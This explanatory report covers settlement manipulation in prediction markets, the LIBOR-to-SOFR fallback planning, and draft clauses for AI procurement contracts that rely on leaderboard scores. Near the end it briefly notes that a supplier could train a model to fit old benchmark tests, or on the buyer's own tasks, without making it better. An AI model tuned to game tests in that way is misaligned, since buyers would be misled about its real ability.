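*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch in February 2026. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%, and part of the resulting price change then reversed. A side that the market considered at least 90% likely to win normally lost 1% of the time, but 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of trading ran against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that together made $8.2 million in the five-minute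 periods with such bursts and broke even in the rest.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon it was averaging over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the result only a sixth as much as before. The suspicious pattern largely disappeared, and 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because Dai and colleagues chose the accounts partly for their earlier profits. But late bursts of trading also stopped changing who won, and that finding doesn't depend on how they chose the accounts.

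Arena's scores combine many votes, so a burst of votes in the last minutes before a check would hardly move an established model. A single check is more vulnerable to a new filter or a change of formula. If a platform averaged seven daily scores, a change on the last day that raised a model's score by 14 points would raise its average by only two. Averaging would not help against a change made before the seven days began, and the terms would need to state how many days a new model must be on the list.

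### What finance does when a benchmark ends

After banks manipulated LIBOR, regulators decided to phase it out, although trillions of dollars in contracts depended on it. Many older contracts had fallback terms meant only for a short interruption. Under these terms, someone would ask banks for quotes and, if that failed, keep using the last published rate. A variable-rate loan would then have become a fixed-rate loan, which neither side had agreed to.

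The main replacement for LIBOR in dollar contracts was SOFR, a rate based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. SOFR was usually lower than LIBOR, so replacing LIBOR with SOFR alone would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The trade body for swaps therefore wrote terms that add a fixed amount to SOFR, equal to the median difference between the two rates over five years. For the three-month rate this was about 0.26 percentage points, so a SOFR of 5.00% became 5.26%. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that supplied a replacement rate for contracts with no workable fallback.

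Article 28 of the EU's Benchmarks Regulation also requires banks and other supervised firms that use a benchmark to keep written plans for what they will do if it changes materially or ends. Where feasible, they must name an alternative and explain why it is suitable. They must reflect these plans in their contracts with clients.

AI buyers could copy the planning for the switch from LIBOR to SOFR more easily than the fixed adjustment between the two rates. LIBOR and SOFR measured related interest rates and overlapped for years, but the factor that converts scores between two versions of an AI index can differ greatly from model to model.

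### Buying an AI model

Published tenders or company policies that require a place in a public AI ranking are hard to find, perhaps because buyers use rankings mainly to draw up a first list of candidates. A public buyer in the EU would also have to justify such a requirement, because technical specifications must give suppliers equal access to the tender.

A buyer who puts a score in a contract can easily end up with a meaningless requirement, because the ranking's rules can change. Suppose a contract had required GPT-5.6 Sol to keep at least 55 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. New rules lowered its score from 61 in early September 2026 to 47 a week later, so the supplier would have been in breach without changing the model.

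A band, meaning a permitted distance from the leader, works better. Even so, Sol went from five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 to six, enough to fail a five-point band. The contract therefore needs a clause for rule changes as well. A one-year purchase could use terms like these:

1. **Score.** "Score" means the model's score on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at the effort setting the Buyer will use. Both parties keep a dated copy of the results.
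2. **Band.** At signing and after six months, the Score must be no more than six points below the highest Score of any model the Buyer could then purchase at a comparable setting. Rank does not matter.
3. **Buyer's test.** The model must complete at least 150 of 200 tasks from the Buyer's own work, which the Supplier has not seen before the test. An expert whom both parties accept decides disputed marks.
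4. **Rule change.** A rule change alone is not a breach. The parties use the old version for up to 90 days if the evaluator still publishes comparable scores. They then agree on a new band, using at least ten models with scores under both versions. If they cannot agree, only clause 3 applies.
5. **Corrections.** If the evaluator corrects an error within 60 days of a review, the parties use the corrected Score.
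6. **End of the ranking.** If the evaluator stops publishing the index, only clause 3 applies.

The six-point band is a starting figure that a buyer should adjust to the index. The best open-weight model would have fallen within it under version 4.3 but outside it under version 5. On Arena, a band narrower than five points would make little sense, because Arena treats models that close as statistically indistinguishable.

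The pass mark in clause 3, 150 of the 200 tasks, leaves room for bad luck. A model that can do 80% of the buyer's work should complete 160 tasks on average and would fall below 150 less than 5% of the time. The buyer's staff have to write and mark the tasks, but the test measures the work the buyer is paying for and still works if the evaluator changes its rules. If the developer hosts the model, the buyer should replace the tasks for the next review or forbid training on them in the contract.

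### What it costs to keep an old version

A contract permanently tied to an old version of a ranking avoids surprises, but newer models soon won't have scores under that version. Arena added 13 entries to its text leaderboard in September 2026. A buyer comparing five newer models under version 4.1.1 would have to pay to run them itself. If each run cost as much as Astra's, the total would be about $15,000, or 1.5% of a $1 million purchase but 30% of a $50,000 one.

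Often no outsider could run the old version at any price, because its questions are private and the models that graded it have been retired. A supplier could also train a model for the old tests and meet the contract without making it any better at the buyer's work. Ninety days is long enough for the parties to agree on a new band, and by then Arena will probably have added dozens of models.
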